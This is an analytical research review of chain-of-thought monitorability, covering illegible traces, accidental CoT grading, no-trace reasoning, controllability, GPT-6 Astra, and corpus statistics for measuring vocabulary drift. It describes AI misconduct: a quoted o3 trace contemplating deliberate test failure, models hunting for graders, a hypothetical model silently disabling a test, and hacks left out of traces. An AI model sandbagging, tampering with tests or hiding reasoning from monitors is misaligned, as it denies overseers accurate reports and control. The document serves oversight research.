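For a while there seemed to be good evidence that o3 was not the only model with odd vocabulary in its traces. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their traces before giving coherent answers. The traces of Claude models were more legible.

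nostalgebraist had used R1 a good deal and did not recognise this description. The examples looked like the output of a badly configured server, which can make a model lapse into nearly random words. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again through a different hosting company. The test used 100 graduate-level science questions without their multiple-choice options, with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the traces were.

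The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in Jose's paper. R1 also got fewer questions wrong, 29% with the second host compared with 40% with the first. The difference was largest on the questions that had produced the worst traces in the original run, where the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. If the second host had damaged the model, accuracy probably would not have improved, so the fault was almost certainly in the original set-up.

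In his reply, Jose accepts that bad set-ups contaminated his results and that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He thinks the QwQ results may be less sensitive to the choice of host, though he isn't confident. He also notes that illegible text could help a model reach an answer even if clear text would help it more.

The episode removes much of the evidence that strange traces occur across companies. A change of server between two checkpoints could also be mistaken for a change in the model's language, so researchers measuring drift should run every checkpoint on the same software with the same settings and check that accuracy is about as expected.

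### Plain traces and the pressure behind them

The comparison between companies is informative only if the companies avoided training against the traces. Schoen doubts that they did, and Anthropic has since disclosed several lapses. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error gave the reward function access to the trace in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic had also exposed the traces of the older Opus 4 to oversight, apparently because it had no clear policy on whether to avoid this.

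A grader that can see the trace may give a lower reward for reasoning that looks confused or improper, even if nobody asked it to judge the reasoning. The model can then learn to write tidier traces without behaving any better.

These disclosures weaken one of nostalgebraist's arguments. Anthropic had said that, starting with the Claude 4.5 models, it stopped deliberately rewarding traces but still fine-tuned new models on traces from older ones. The newer models' traces remained legible, which nostalgebraist took as a sign that a good starting point was enough to keep them legible. That inference no longer holds for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Mythos, because some of their training did put pressure on the trace.

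However, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that the accidents were not the main reason for Claude's plain style. He thinks Claude does not distinguish strongly between its trace and its answer, and sometimes reasons in the answer. If so, training that polishes the answers would also affect the traces.

If Greenblatt is right, Claude's traces are weak evidence of what outcome rewards do by themselves, but they would suggest that ordinary commercial training tends to keep traces in plain English, whether or not anyone intends it. That would make o3 less useful as a guide to future models, but it would also make plain traces less trustworthy. Redwood Research warns that this kind of training gives overseers less reason to believe that a trace reflects a model's intention to misbehave.

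Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a problem similar to Anthropic's at OpenAI, which discovered that graders had access to the traces in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. If those models write more plainly than o3, that is therefore weak evidence that o3's habits would have faded without intervention.

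nostalgebraist replies that pressure on a trace does not necessarily make it more readable. o3's safety training included fine-tuning on example traces, and its own traces apparently became harder to read. It is not obvious that showing some traces to a grader, with no instructions about them, would have had a more orderly effect at Anthropic.

### Before and after o3's safety training

Schoen's finding that o3's extreme loops came largely from safety training partly supports the harmless view, because it ties the most bizarre text to one stage of one model's training. But it also means that lucky successes under RLVR cannot fully explain the loops, since supervised fine-tuning doesn't reward right answers.

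Some of the odd words appeared before safety training began. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen quotes a trace from an earlier checkpoint in which the model considers failing a test on purpose. The model reasons that the examiners could not tell a cunning model from an incompetent one. It then writes, "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance", and concludes from this that a low score would require cunning after all.

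The three odd words appear where a person might have written "but wait". An overseer could delete them and still follow the argument, including the part about failing on purpose, so odd vocabulary looks harmless in phrases like this one.

The view that odd vocabulary is mostly harmless is less convincing for familiar words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", whose meanings shifted during capabilities training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model also reasoned more explicitly about reward over the same period, and that it sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. These words were therefore part of reasoning that the model acted on, whatever first made them common. In one set of tests, reasoning about oversight became much more common while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer traces do not explain the increase.

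One participant in the LessWrong debate is unimpressed by this sort of change, saying that bored nine-year-olds could invent more of a new language in five minutes. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects an alien language. But even a single familiar word can mislead a monitor if it has a private meaning and the monitor reads it in the ordinary sense.

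## The view that monitoring can fail in plain English

A monitor can also miss misconduct when every word in a trace has its usual meaning. In the payroll example, the model might disable the overtime test without writing anything about the decision, or write only "Updating the test file now". On this view, vocabulary is the wrong thing to measure, because it could stay the same across checkpoints while the monitor caught less and less misconduct.

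On this view, monitoring can fail without any change in a model's English, because the model may be able to reason without writing (no-CoT capability) or to shape what it does write (CoT controllability). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

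### Reasoning without writing

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can complete only a limited number of dependent steps per token, and longer chains of reasoning have to go through the trace. If a task takes 60 dependent steps and a model can manage 20 per token, the model has to write out at least two intermediate results, which a monitor can read. A model that can manage 60 per token can give the answer without writing any out.

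To measure this capability, researchers make a model answer at once, with no trace. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with problems from mathematics competitions. It reports a time horizon, which is the length of problem, in human working time, that the model gets right half the time. A simple curve for estimating a horizon is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time the problem takes a person, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls on longer problems. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

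OpenAI found that models reason better without a trace when their base model has a lower perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) )

so a model that gives every token of the text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. This is the base model's perplexity on text that already exists. It says nothing about how the later reasoning model words its traces.

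draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and describes the correlation as strong. A plausible reason is that human text often leaves out the working. To predict what comes after "17 × 24 =", a model has to do the multiplication internally, since the text doesn't show the steps. A model that gets better at predicting such text has got better at unwritten reasoning. The correlation alone can't prove this, because base models with lower perplexity tend to differ in other ways too, such as size and training data.

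If the link holds, though, progress in pretraining makes the trace less necessary before reinforcement learning begins. A researcher who compared only checkpoints from one RLVR run would miss that change, because the earliest checkpoint would already have the extra capability.

According to OpenAI, some architectural changes also improve a model's ability to reason without a written trace. A looped transformer, for example, sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can complete more steps between written words. draganover cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has this design, and argues that the design can add to the effect of lower perplexity.

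### Choosing what to write

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of controllability called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score is the share of its traces that comply.

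The 13 models in the study scored only 0.1% to 15.4%. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring the trace raised their scores only slightly. An automated search for prompts that elicit more control improved scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new instructions, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

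OpenAI took this as good news, since a model that can't keep a word out of its trace on request may also be unable to keep a plan out. The inference is fairly weak, because writing in lowercase would hide nothing from a monitor, and leaving out one sentence about a disabled test might be much easier than adding a word to every sentence. CoT-Control could overestimate or underestimate the ability that matters, according to the study. CoT-Control also measures what a model can do when asked, not what it does unprompted.

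A model that can follow an instruction to avoid keywords can reason about enzymes in a biochemistry question without writing "enzyme". The more controllable a model is, the less a researcher can infer from a word's absence from the corpus.

The low scores also did not cover at least one important model. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Cheng (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its trace than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed this when the model came out because CoT-Control did not exist yet.

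OpenAI's two studies differ on how reinforcement learning affects controllability. In March, OpenAI reported that controllability rose with model size but fell with longer reasoning and more training. The controllability score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than 90% during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on data generated by other models.

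These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training contains. The OLMo run trained one small model on one subject, whereas developers train frontier models on many kinds of task, some of which may reward close attention to instructions. The effect of model-generated data would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that models pick up their style from older models' traces. If a model can inherit "illusions" that way, it might also inherit some control over its reasoning. Either way, developers can't assume that more RLVR will keep controllability low, so they would have to test it at each checkpoint.

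### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. Both of the abilities described above had grown:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on mathematics with no trace (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
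| Traces that obey an instruction about their form (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The change in time horizon is large enough that, if k is 1 in the curve given earlier, Sol would solve a ten-minute problem without a trace about 26% of the time and Astra about 76%. AISI warns that the time-horizon estimate for Astra may be too high, because some of the problems may have appeared in its training data.

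Shorter traces can't fully explain the rise in controllability. Models control short traces better than long ones, so Astra could have scored higher just by writing less. But the gap between the models remains wide when their traces are of similar length.

AISI did not test whether Astra gets past monitors, and makes no claim about its overall monitorability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes avoid detection when researchers instructed it to.

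OpenAI found no evidence of steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides its working inside text that seems to be about something else. The researchers asked Astra to solve mathematics problems in secret while it worked on a software task. The problems took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, so it had to write out its working. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that saw both its trace and its actions always noticed the mathematics. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, which is also fairly conspicuous in a software task, so subtler reasoning might be harder to spot.

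OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is reassuring about elaborate schemes, but less so about simple misconduct within a difficult task. Repairing the payroll program might take thousands of words of innocent reasoning, while deciding to disable the overtime test takes a single step. The model could write out its reasoning about the repair in full and omit that step, which is the only part a monitor needs to see.

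Astra's wording also changed, however, so it is not a pure example of monitoring getting harder in plain English. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. A reader can generally follow its traces, but unclear phrases are more frequent. AISI expects that some of these phrases, but not all, would make sense to a reader with the right context, such as the classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules. AISI studied only single-turn tasks, and it has preliminary evidence that long traces become less legible as they go on.

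The drop in monitorability coincided with more unwritten reasoning, greater control and some drift in vocabulary. Comparing two finished models can't establish how much each change contributed. To test the effect of vocabulary, researchers could rewrite the unclear phrases in Astra's traces as plain English and run the monitor again. If the monitor caught no more than before, the vocabulary was not preventing it from catching more.

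The decline may extend beyond OpenAI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### What a flat vocabulary curve would miss

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 coding traces of 2,000 words each from an early checkpoint and the same number from a late one. At each checkpoint, the model tampers with a test in 50 of the tasks. Each of the 50 early traces includes a 20-word sentence disclosing the tampering, but the late traces omit it. A monitor that depended on that sentence would catch all 50 early cases and none of the late ones.

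The admissions make up 1,000 of the two million words in the early corpus, or 0.05%. If they disappeared and everything else stayed the same, any measure of the vocabulary as a whole would barely change. Counting individual words might not help either. If "skip" appears once in each admission and 3,000 times in ordinary discussion of code, losing the admissions lowers its count from 3,050 to 3,000. Chance alone would typically produce a larger difference between two samples, about 78.

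A flat vocabulary-drift curve is therefore not enough to show that monitoring still works. It is evidence against one cause of failure, a change in the model's words, but it doesn't show whether the model still writes down what an overseer needs to know.

Defenders of word counts can reply that counting also reveals what a model has stopped saying, provided the researcher counts within the right subset of traces. In the example, admissions fall from 50 to zero among the 50 traces in which the model tampered, an unmistakable drop that is invisible in the corpus as a whole.

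Google seems to have observed something similar in a small training run that was not part of any production model, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, which Cheng quotes. The training put direct pressure on the trace. Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) increased by 26%, while hacking-related terms in the traces became 61% less frequent, a fall of about 69% relative to those features. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the thoughts were not visible, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate.

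This supports the reply, but only for misconduct that a researcher can identify without the trace. Google could look for hacks in the solutions. When a model deliberately does badly on a test, its answers may look like honest mistakes, so researchers can't tell which traces should contain an admission. A decline in hacking terms could also mean that the model had stopped hacking, which would be good news. In this run, pressure on the trace caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks, so the result doesn't show whether a growing ability to reason without writing would leave the same gap.

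Trace length is easier to measure than vocabulary drift. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that longer traces are generally more monitorable. Short traces give an overseer less to read, and the controllability results suggest that models have more control over them. A steady fall in words per trace on a fixed set of problems would be a reason to look more closely, even if the vocabulary had not changed.

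But traces also get shorter when a model becomes more efficient. On a software reverse-engineering test, with four attempts at each problem, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems and Sol solved 68.7%, while Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens. Most developers would call that progress, but the token count doesn't show whether Astra skipped wasted effort or did more of the reasoning internally.

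A developer could tell these apart by giving every checkpoint the same problems twice, once with a trace and once without. Suppose an early checkpoint gets 80% right with a trace and 20% without, while a late one gets 85% and 75%. The benefit of the trace has fallen from 60 percentage points to 10, so the model depends much less on writing out its reasoning. If accuracy without a trace had stayed at 20%, the shorter traces would suggest that the model was writing more efficiently.

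The same test would make vocabulary measurements more informative. On problems a checkpoint can solve without a trace, the wording may have little to do with how it reached the answer. On problems it can solve only with a trace, at least some of the reasoning has to be in the text, so a change in wording is more likely to affect what an overseer can follow. A study of drift could report the two groups separately at each checkpoint.

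## Has the vocabulary changed? Testing with keyness

Testing any of the three views requires knowing which words have changed. Corpus linguists find these words with keyness, a measure of how much more or less frequent a word is in the target corpus than in the reference corpus. They calculate it for every word in the two corpora and sort the results, so they don't have to choose words in advance.

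A fixed list, such as the ten reflective words DeepSeek's experts chose, can miss a habit. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "wait" through the training of open models and compiled figures for 120 of them. Most models that learned from other models' reasoning traces picked up "wait". One exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, hardly ever writes it and opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. A keyness list would include both words even if nobody had thought to look for them.

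### Building the corpora

Keyness reflects every difference between two corpora, so the traces should differ only in which checkpoint produced them. Each checkpoint should get the same problems in the same format. If the early traces are about arithmetic and the late ones about software, "denominator" will become less frequent and "compile" more frequent, regardless of how training has affected the model's style.

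The format of the prompt also affects the measured change. Kou and colleagues tested a small OLMo-3 model before and after RL-Zero, a run in which the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. On school arithmetic, "wait" rose from 4.62 to 17.10 uses per 1,000 tokens. On science and engineering questions with five worked examples in the prompt, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.22, perhaps because the model was copying the style of the examples.

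Sampling settings can affect a count more than training does. The most important is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next token. At a temperature of 1.0, use of "wait" on competition mathematics rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens over the OLMo-3 run. At 0.6, it rose from 5.1 to 76.5. The increase between the same two checkpoints is therefore 2.5-fold or 15-fold, depending only on the temperature. *DeepSeek-R1* reports more repetition and large differences between checkpoints when the model always took the most likely token. A researcher should use one temperature for the whole series, then repeat the count at another to see whether the result holds.

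The engineer should count words rather than tokens, because the tokenizer splits "Wait," and "wait" differently. Kou and colleagues searched the ordinary text for every spelling. In the OLMo-3 run, the word became 2.5 times as frequent overall, but "Wait," with a capital and a comma rose only from about 4.4 to about 4.7 uses per 1,000 tokens. Its share of all uses fell from 88.9% to 37.5% as the model took to writing things like "Wait no". A search for "Wait," alone would therefore have shown almost no change.

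Code and formulas should be counted separately from prose. A variable called "total" may occur fifty times in a trace, but those occurrences are not evidence about the model's English. If formulas take up more of each trace at later checkpoints, the rate of every ordinary word will fall even if the prose stays the same. Text that the model copies from the prompt should also be left out of the prose counts.

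In *Counting trees*, Dobrovoljc (2026) faced a similar problem when comparing sentence structures in speech and writing. Punctuation in a transcript comes from the transcriber, so Dobrovoljc removed it from both corpora, then made a further version without false starts and other hesitations. The two steps cut the English speech corpus from 80,930 words to 67,031. A study of traces could also compare more than one version of its corpora, but the main version should keep "wait" and "hmm", since they may be part of the drift.

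Correct and wrong attempts also belong in separate corpora, because accuracy usually rises during training. Suppose a model writes "wait" twice per 1,000 words in correct traces and eight times in wrong ones, at every checkpoint. If accuracy rises from 20% to 80% and all traces are equally long, the overall rate falls from 6.8 to 3.2, even though the model uses the word as often as before in each kind of trace.

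Traces that hit the length limit form a third group, because a model stuck in a loop tends to keep generating until it is cut off. In the OLMo-3 series at the lower temperature, 17.8% of the base model's responses and 29.1% of the final model's reached the limit.

### Choosing a reference

The reference corpus determines which question keyness answers. Four are practical for reasoning traces:

| Reference corpus | Question it answers | What else it picks up |
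|---|---|---|
| The model's traces from the first checkpoint | Which words became more or less common during training? | Changes in how the model solves the problems |
| Human worked solutions to the same problems | How does the trace differ from the way people write up this work? | The difference between thinking aloud and a polished solution |
| General web text | Which words would strike an ordinary reader as odd? | The subject matter of the problems |
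| The model's own final answers | Is the vocabulary peculiar to the trace? | The style that developers train into answers |

Only a comparison with an early checkpoint measures change over the run. A model that learned to write "hmm" before reinforcement learning began will already differ from human solutions at the first checkpoint, because people delete their hesitations before they publish. Words like "integer" and "triangle" will stand out in any set of mathematics traces compared with web text. But outsiders can use the same web text for every model, which lets them compare models from companies that won't release their early checkpoints.

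Comparing traces with final answers could help with a dispute described earlier. Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Claude hardly distinguishes its trace from its answer. If he is right, comparing Claude's traces with its own answers to the same problems should turn up few key words, while doing the same for o3 should turn up many. The comparison would also show whether an odd word has spread to everything a model writes, as "goblin" did in ChatGPT.

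Even the first checkpoint needs care, because developers often alternate reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes five stages in R1's training. In the second, the developers fine-tuned a model on traces that included some from R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected. In the fourth, they discarded the model from the earlier stages and restarted from the original base model. A difference in a word's frequency between the first stage and the last could therefore have come from the annotators' edits. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the reference has to be the last checkpoint before the reinforcement learning stage being studied.

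### Log-likelihood and log ratio

Linguists use one statistic to judge how strong the evidence for a difference is, and another to judge how large the difference is. Suppose a word occurs a times in a target corpus of c words, and b times in a reference corpus of d words. If its true rate were the same in both, the expected counts would be

E₁ = c(a + b) / (c + d)  and  E₂ = d(a + b) / (c + d)

The log-likelihood statistic compares the observed counts with these:

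LL = 2 · [ a · ln(a / E₁) + b · ln(b / E₂) ]

The log ratio compares the two rates directly:

log ratio = log₂( (a / c) / (b / d) )

Suppose "overshadow" occurs 240 times in a million words of late traces and 12 times in a million words from the first checkpoint. The expected count is 126 in each, so

LL = 2 · [ 240 · ln(240 / 126) + 12 · ln(12 / 126) ] ≈ 253

log ratio = log₂(240 / 12) ≈ 4.3

A log-likelihood above 3.84 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if the rates were equal and the uses were independent, so 253 looks like overwhelming evidence that the rates differ. The log ratio means the word's frequency has doubled a little over four times.

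With ten times as much text and the same rates, the log-likelihood would be about 2,529, while the log ratio would still be 4.3. Sorting words by log-likelihood therefore favours common words and large corpora. CASS's *Log Ratio*, an introduction from a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, proposes the log ratio as a better statistic for finding key words. The linguist Costas Gabrielatos also argues for ranking words by the size of the difference, which he measures as the percentage change in the rate (1,900% in this example).

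Words that have become rarer get a negative log ratio, and they could matter more for monitoring than words that have become more common. In the Google training run described earlier, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the traces, a log ratio of about −1.4. A researcher who looked only at the top of the list would miss these terms.

### When one trace supplies most of the uses

Reasoning models sometimes get stuck in loops, and a single looping trace can repeat a word often enough to make it a key word. Suppose 200 of the 240 uses of "overshadow" come from one such trace. Without that trace, the count is 40, the log ratio falls from 4.3 to 1.7, and the log-likelihood falls from 253 to about 16.

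A keyness result should therefore come with a measure of dispersion, meaning how evenly the uses are spread across traces. Stefan Gries, a corpus linguist, devised one called the deviation of proportions:

DP = ½ · Σ_i | s_i − v_i |

where s_i is trace i's share of all the words in the corpus and v_i is its share of the uses of this word. A value of 0 means the word is spread in proportion to the text, and a value near 1 means it is concentrated in very little of it.

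DP is less helpful for rare words, because most traces don't contain them even when they are spread evenly. In a set of 1,000 traces of 1,000 words each, DP is 0.76 if 240 different traces contain "overshadow" once, and 0.96 if one trace contains it 200 times and 40 others contain it once. The two cases are much easier to tell apart by the number of traces that contain the word, which is 240 in the first and 41 in the second.

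Counting the traces that contain the word also gives a second log ratio. If the 12 uses at the first checkpoint came from 12 of 1,000 traces, the share of traces with the word rose from 1.2% to 4.1%, a log ratio of about 1.8. This is close to the result without the loop, and it doesn't require deciding which traces to exclude.

The results should still account for loops, though. If loops become more common during training, that is also a change in the model's language, and it matters to anyone who has to read the traces. The fairest report would give both the share of traces containing the word and its total rate, so that readers can see how much of a rise comes from repetition.

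### Why almost every word looks significant

A late checkpoint might use 20,000 different words. Even if training had not changed how often any of them appears, a test with the usual one-in-twenty threshold would still flag about 1,000. In large corpora, small differences also become significant. Suppose "so" rises from 1,000 uses per million words to 1,050. With a million words from each checkpoint, the log-likelihood is 1.2, well below the threshold. With 100 million words from each, it is 122, although no reader would notice a 5% change.

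*Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) argues that the hypothesis behind a significance test, that any difference between corpora is random, is always false because people never choose words at random. With enough data, the test will nearly always reject that hypothesis, even when the link between a word and a corpus is arbitrary.

In *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, Gries (2010) replies that the tests can work once the researcher corrects for the number of words tested. The simplest correction divides the threshold probability by that number, which for 20,000 words raises the required log-likelihood from 3.84 to about 22. Without its loop, "overshadow" scores 16 and would fail, and the number of false alarms would fall from about 1,000 to almost none. "So" would still pass easily because its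 rise is real. The correction deals with Gries's problem but not Kilgarriff's, so a researcher also needs to set a minimum size of difference.

Gries questioned a suggestion to ignore any word whose rate differs by less than a factor of two (a log ratio of 1). That rule would be a poor one for tracking drift. After 400 steps of the OLMo-3 run, "wait" was 1.58 times as frequent as in the base model, and it eventually reached 2.5 times. A twofold cut-off would have dismissed the early part of that rise. For a training run, it would be better to set the cut-off low and require the change to persist over several checkpoints.

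Koplenig (2019) goes further than Kilgarriff and argues that corpus linguists should stop using significance tests altogether. The tests support conclusions about a whole language only if the corpus is a proper sample of it, and collections of naturally occurring text don't meet the tests' assumptions. This objection has less force for reasoning traces. A researcher with access to a checkpoint can define the population exactly, as everything the model would write on a given set of problems at given settings, and can draw as many random samples from it as the budget allows.

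The researcher samples whole traces rather than individual words. A trace that contains "marinade" once is much more likely to contain it again, so a million words from 1,000 traces provide less evidence than the log-likelihood formula assumes. Kou and colleagues use a cluster bootstrap to account for this. They draw problems at random, with replacement, until they have as many as the original set contains, then recalculate the statistic using all the traces for each problem drawn. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

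This procedure would show how much the result depends on the looping trace. Some random draws would leave it out, and others would include it two or three times. If the remaining uses were thinly spread, the interval for the log ratio of "overshadow" would run from about 1 to about 6. The word has probably become more common, but the interval is too wide to tell by how much.

A bootstrap over problems doesn't measure how the results would vary if the developers trained the model again. Kou and colleagues point out that each public series of checkpoints comes from a single training run, so their intervals cover only the variation from sampling traces. The residue explanation allows that the odd words arose by chance, and testing this would require a separate keyness list for each of several runs.

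Kilgarriff shows in *Using Word Frequency Lists to Measure Corpus Homogeneity and Similarity between Corpora* that the similarity of two corpora means little unless we know how much each one varies internally. As a simple check on the whole procedure, a researcher can therefore split the problems into two random halves and compare one checkpoint's traces on each. Since the same model wrote both sets, any key words come from the choice of problems or from chance. If this comparison produces 300 key words and comparing two checkpoints on different problems produces 320, training has not visibly changed the vocabulary.

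### Words missing from the reference

The most interesting words may not occur in the reference corpus, in which case calculating the log ratio requires dividing by zero. Kilgarriff adds a constant to both rates before dividing, but the choice of constant has a large effect. If a word goes from 0 to 240 uses per million, adding 1 gives a ratio of 241, adding 10 gives 25 and adding 100 gives 3.4. The smaller the constant, the more the ranking favours rare words over common ones. It is safer to list new words separately, ordered by how many traces contain them.

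A zero count is also weaker evidence when the reference corpus is small. Kou and colleagues found four uses of "wait" in about 2.4 million tokens from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and none in about 424,000 tokens from its base model. These counts don't show that training introduced the word. Finding no uses in a sample the size of the base model's is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per million, and the trained model's rate was only 1.7 per million, so the word could even have become rarer.

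### What the counts show so far

The largest ratios come from o3. In the forum debate over its language, one participant reported that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent in its traces as in web text, a log ratio of nearly 16. As with "marinade", the odd words were more common on graduate-level science questions than in tests for scheming. Another participant had suspected that people were quoting the strangest one trace in a thousand, but conceded the point in response to these figures.

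A ratio this large partly reflects how rare the word is elsewhere. If a word occurs once in ten million words of web text, a ratio of 60,000 means it occurs six times per 1,000 words in the traces. That would still be easy to notice, but a few long loops could account for much of it, so it matters how many traces contain the word.

OpenAI also used web text as the reference when looking for extreme outliers. That method suits words like "disclaim" and "illusions", which are unusual on any subject, but it is little help with ordinary words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". Both of these became more frequent during training, so a comparison with the first checkpoint might have found them sooner than reading by hand did. Only studying their contexts could reveal their new senses, however.

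"Redwood" is an intermediate case. In one of OpenAI's test settings it reached about 350 uses per million tokens, and across five settings the model used it more often than "OpenAI". A company name at that rate would stand out against almost any reference corpus. But all five settings were alignment tests, so these rates don't measure how often the model uses the word in ordinary work.

The best-known count for a whole training run is DeepSeek's count of "wait" in R1-Zero's responses, which rose sharply after step 8,000. The developers interpreted the rise as a new form of reflection emerging at a specific stage of training. But they used a raw count, and at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this made responses suddenly longer, so part of the rise could be due to the new limit.

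Kou and colleagues measured the rate of the same ten reflective words in OLMo-3. Their combined rate rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 tokens over the RL-Zero run, which is less than double, whereas DeepSeek's raw count had risen five- to sevenfold. The models are different, so this doesn't tell us how much the rate rose in R1-Zero, but it shows that normalising for length is worthwhile. "Wait" alone accounts for about three-fifths of the OLMo-3 increase, and the combined rate of the other nine words rose by only about half. In a second OLMo-3 series, where supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning, the ten-word rate barely changed, from 11.4 to 11.6.

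Public checkpoints from earlier stages also made it possible to trace when "wait" became common. In OLMo-3 it occurred 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage on more selective data that included reasoning traces, and was 4.94 in the finished base model. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 12.4. Log ratios add across stages, so the word's log ratio rose by about 6.9 before reinforcement learning and about 1.3 during it, for a total of 8.3. A researcher who compared the final model with early pretraining and credited the whole difference to reinforcement learning would greatly overstate its effect.

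The same pattern holds for models whose base hardly uses "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to such a base. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. In the remaining run, it rose from almost zero to 0.29.

For this one word, nostalgebraist is largely right that the starting point matters more than the amount of training. The result is weaker evidence about drift in general, because "wait" is a normal English word that fine-tuning data can easily supply, whereas it is unclear how o3 came to write "parted illusions". The runs also used only English mathematics and models of at most 32 billion parameters. A full keyness list for the same checkpoints would show whether other, less expected words became more frequent while the frequency of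 "wait" stayed the same.

### Separating a jump from a trend

Many words drift slowly throughout training, so comparing the first and last checkpoints can't show whether a particular event affected a word's frequency. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues faced the same problem when they looked for signs of AI assistance in biomedical abstracts, where some words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed. They projected each word's earlier trend forward and compared the projection with the word's observed frequency. "Delves" appeared far more often than projected. They called the surplus excess vocabulary, by analogy with the excess deaths that epidemiologists calculate for a pandemic.

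The method measures the share of texts that contain a word. If p is the observed share and q is the projected one, then

excess gap = p − q  and  excess ratio = p / q

The gap between a word's actual and projected frequency highlights common words, while the ratio highlights rare ones. Nobody appears to have applied this method to reasoning traces, but it would transfer easily. Suppose a word appears in 1.0% of traces at step 6,000 and 1.2% at step 7,000. A straight line through those points projects 1.6% at step 9,000. If the actual figure is 8%, the gap is 6.4 percentage points and the ratio is 5. At least 6.4% of the traces then contain the word for a reason the earlier trend doesn't explain.

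DeepSeek's change to the length limit and the start of o3's safety training at OpenAI would both be good cases for this. The researcher would project each word's frequency forward from the checkpoints before the event and list the words that appeared more often than projected. To avoid being misled by chance, they could choose the words using half of the problems and measure the excess on the other half.

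Traces vary in length more than scientific abstracts do, and a longer trace has more chances to contain any given word. The researcher should therefore use an equal stretch of each trace, such as the first 1,000 words. Language also changes less smoothly during training than it does in a scientific field. In OLMo-3, the rate of "wait" climbed to 17.0 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900 and then fell to 12.4, so extending a straight line from the middle of the run would have badly overestimated the later rate. If the budget allows, a second copy of the run that continues without the event is a better baseline.

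### From a changed word to its cause

Keyness can show that wording changed, when it changed and by how much. If the corpora differ only in the checkpoint that produced them, it can also show that the training between checkpoints caused the change, but not which part of the training did. Kou and colleagues trained a model from the OLMo-3 base with their own recipe, which did not penalise departures from the starting model. After 400 steps, "wait" was 0.81 times as frequent as in the base, compared with 1.58 times in the developers' run. Both runs rewarded correct answers on mathematics, so outcome rewards alone don't explain the rise.

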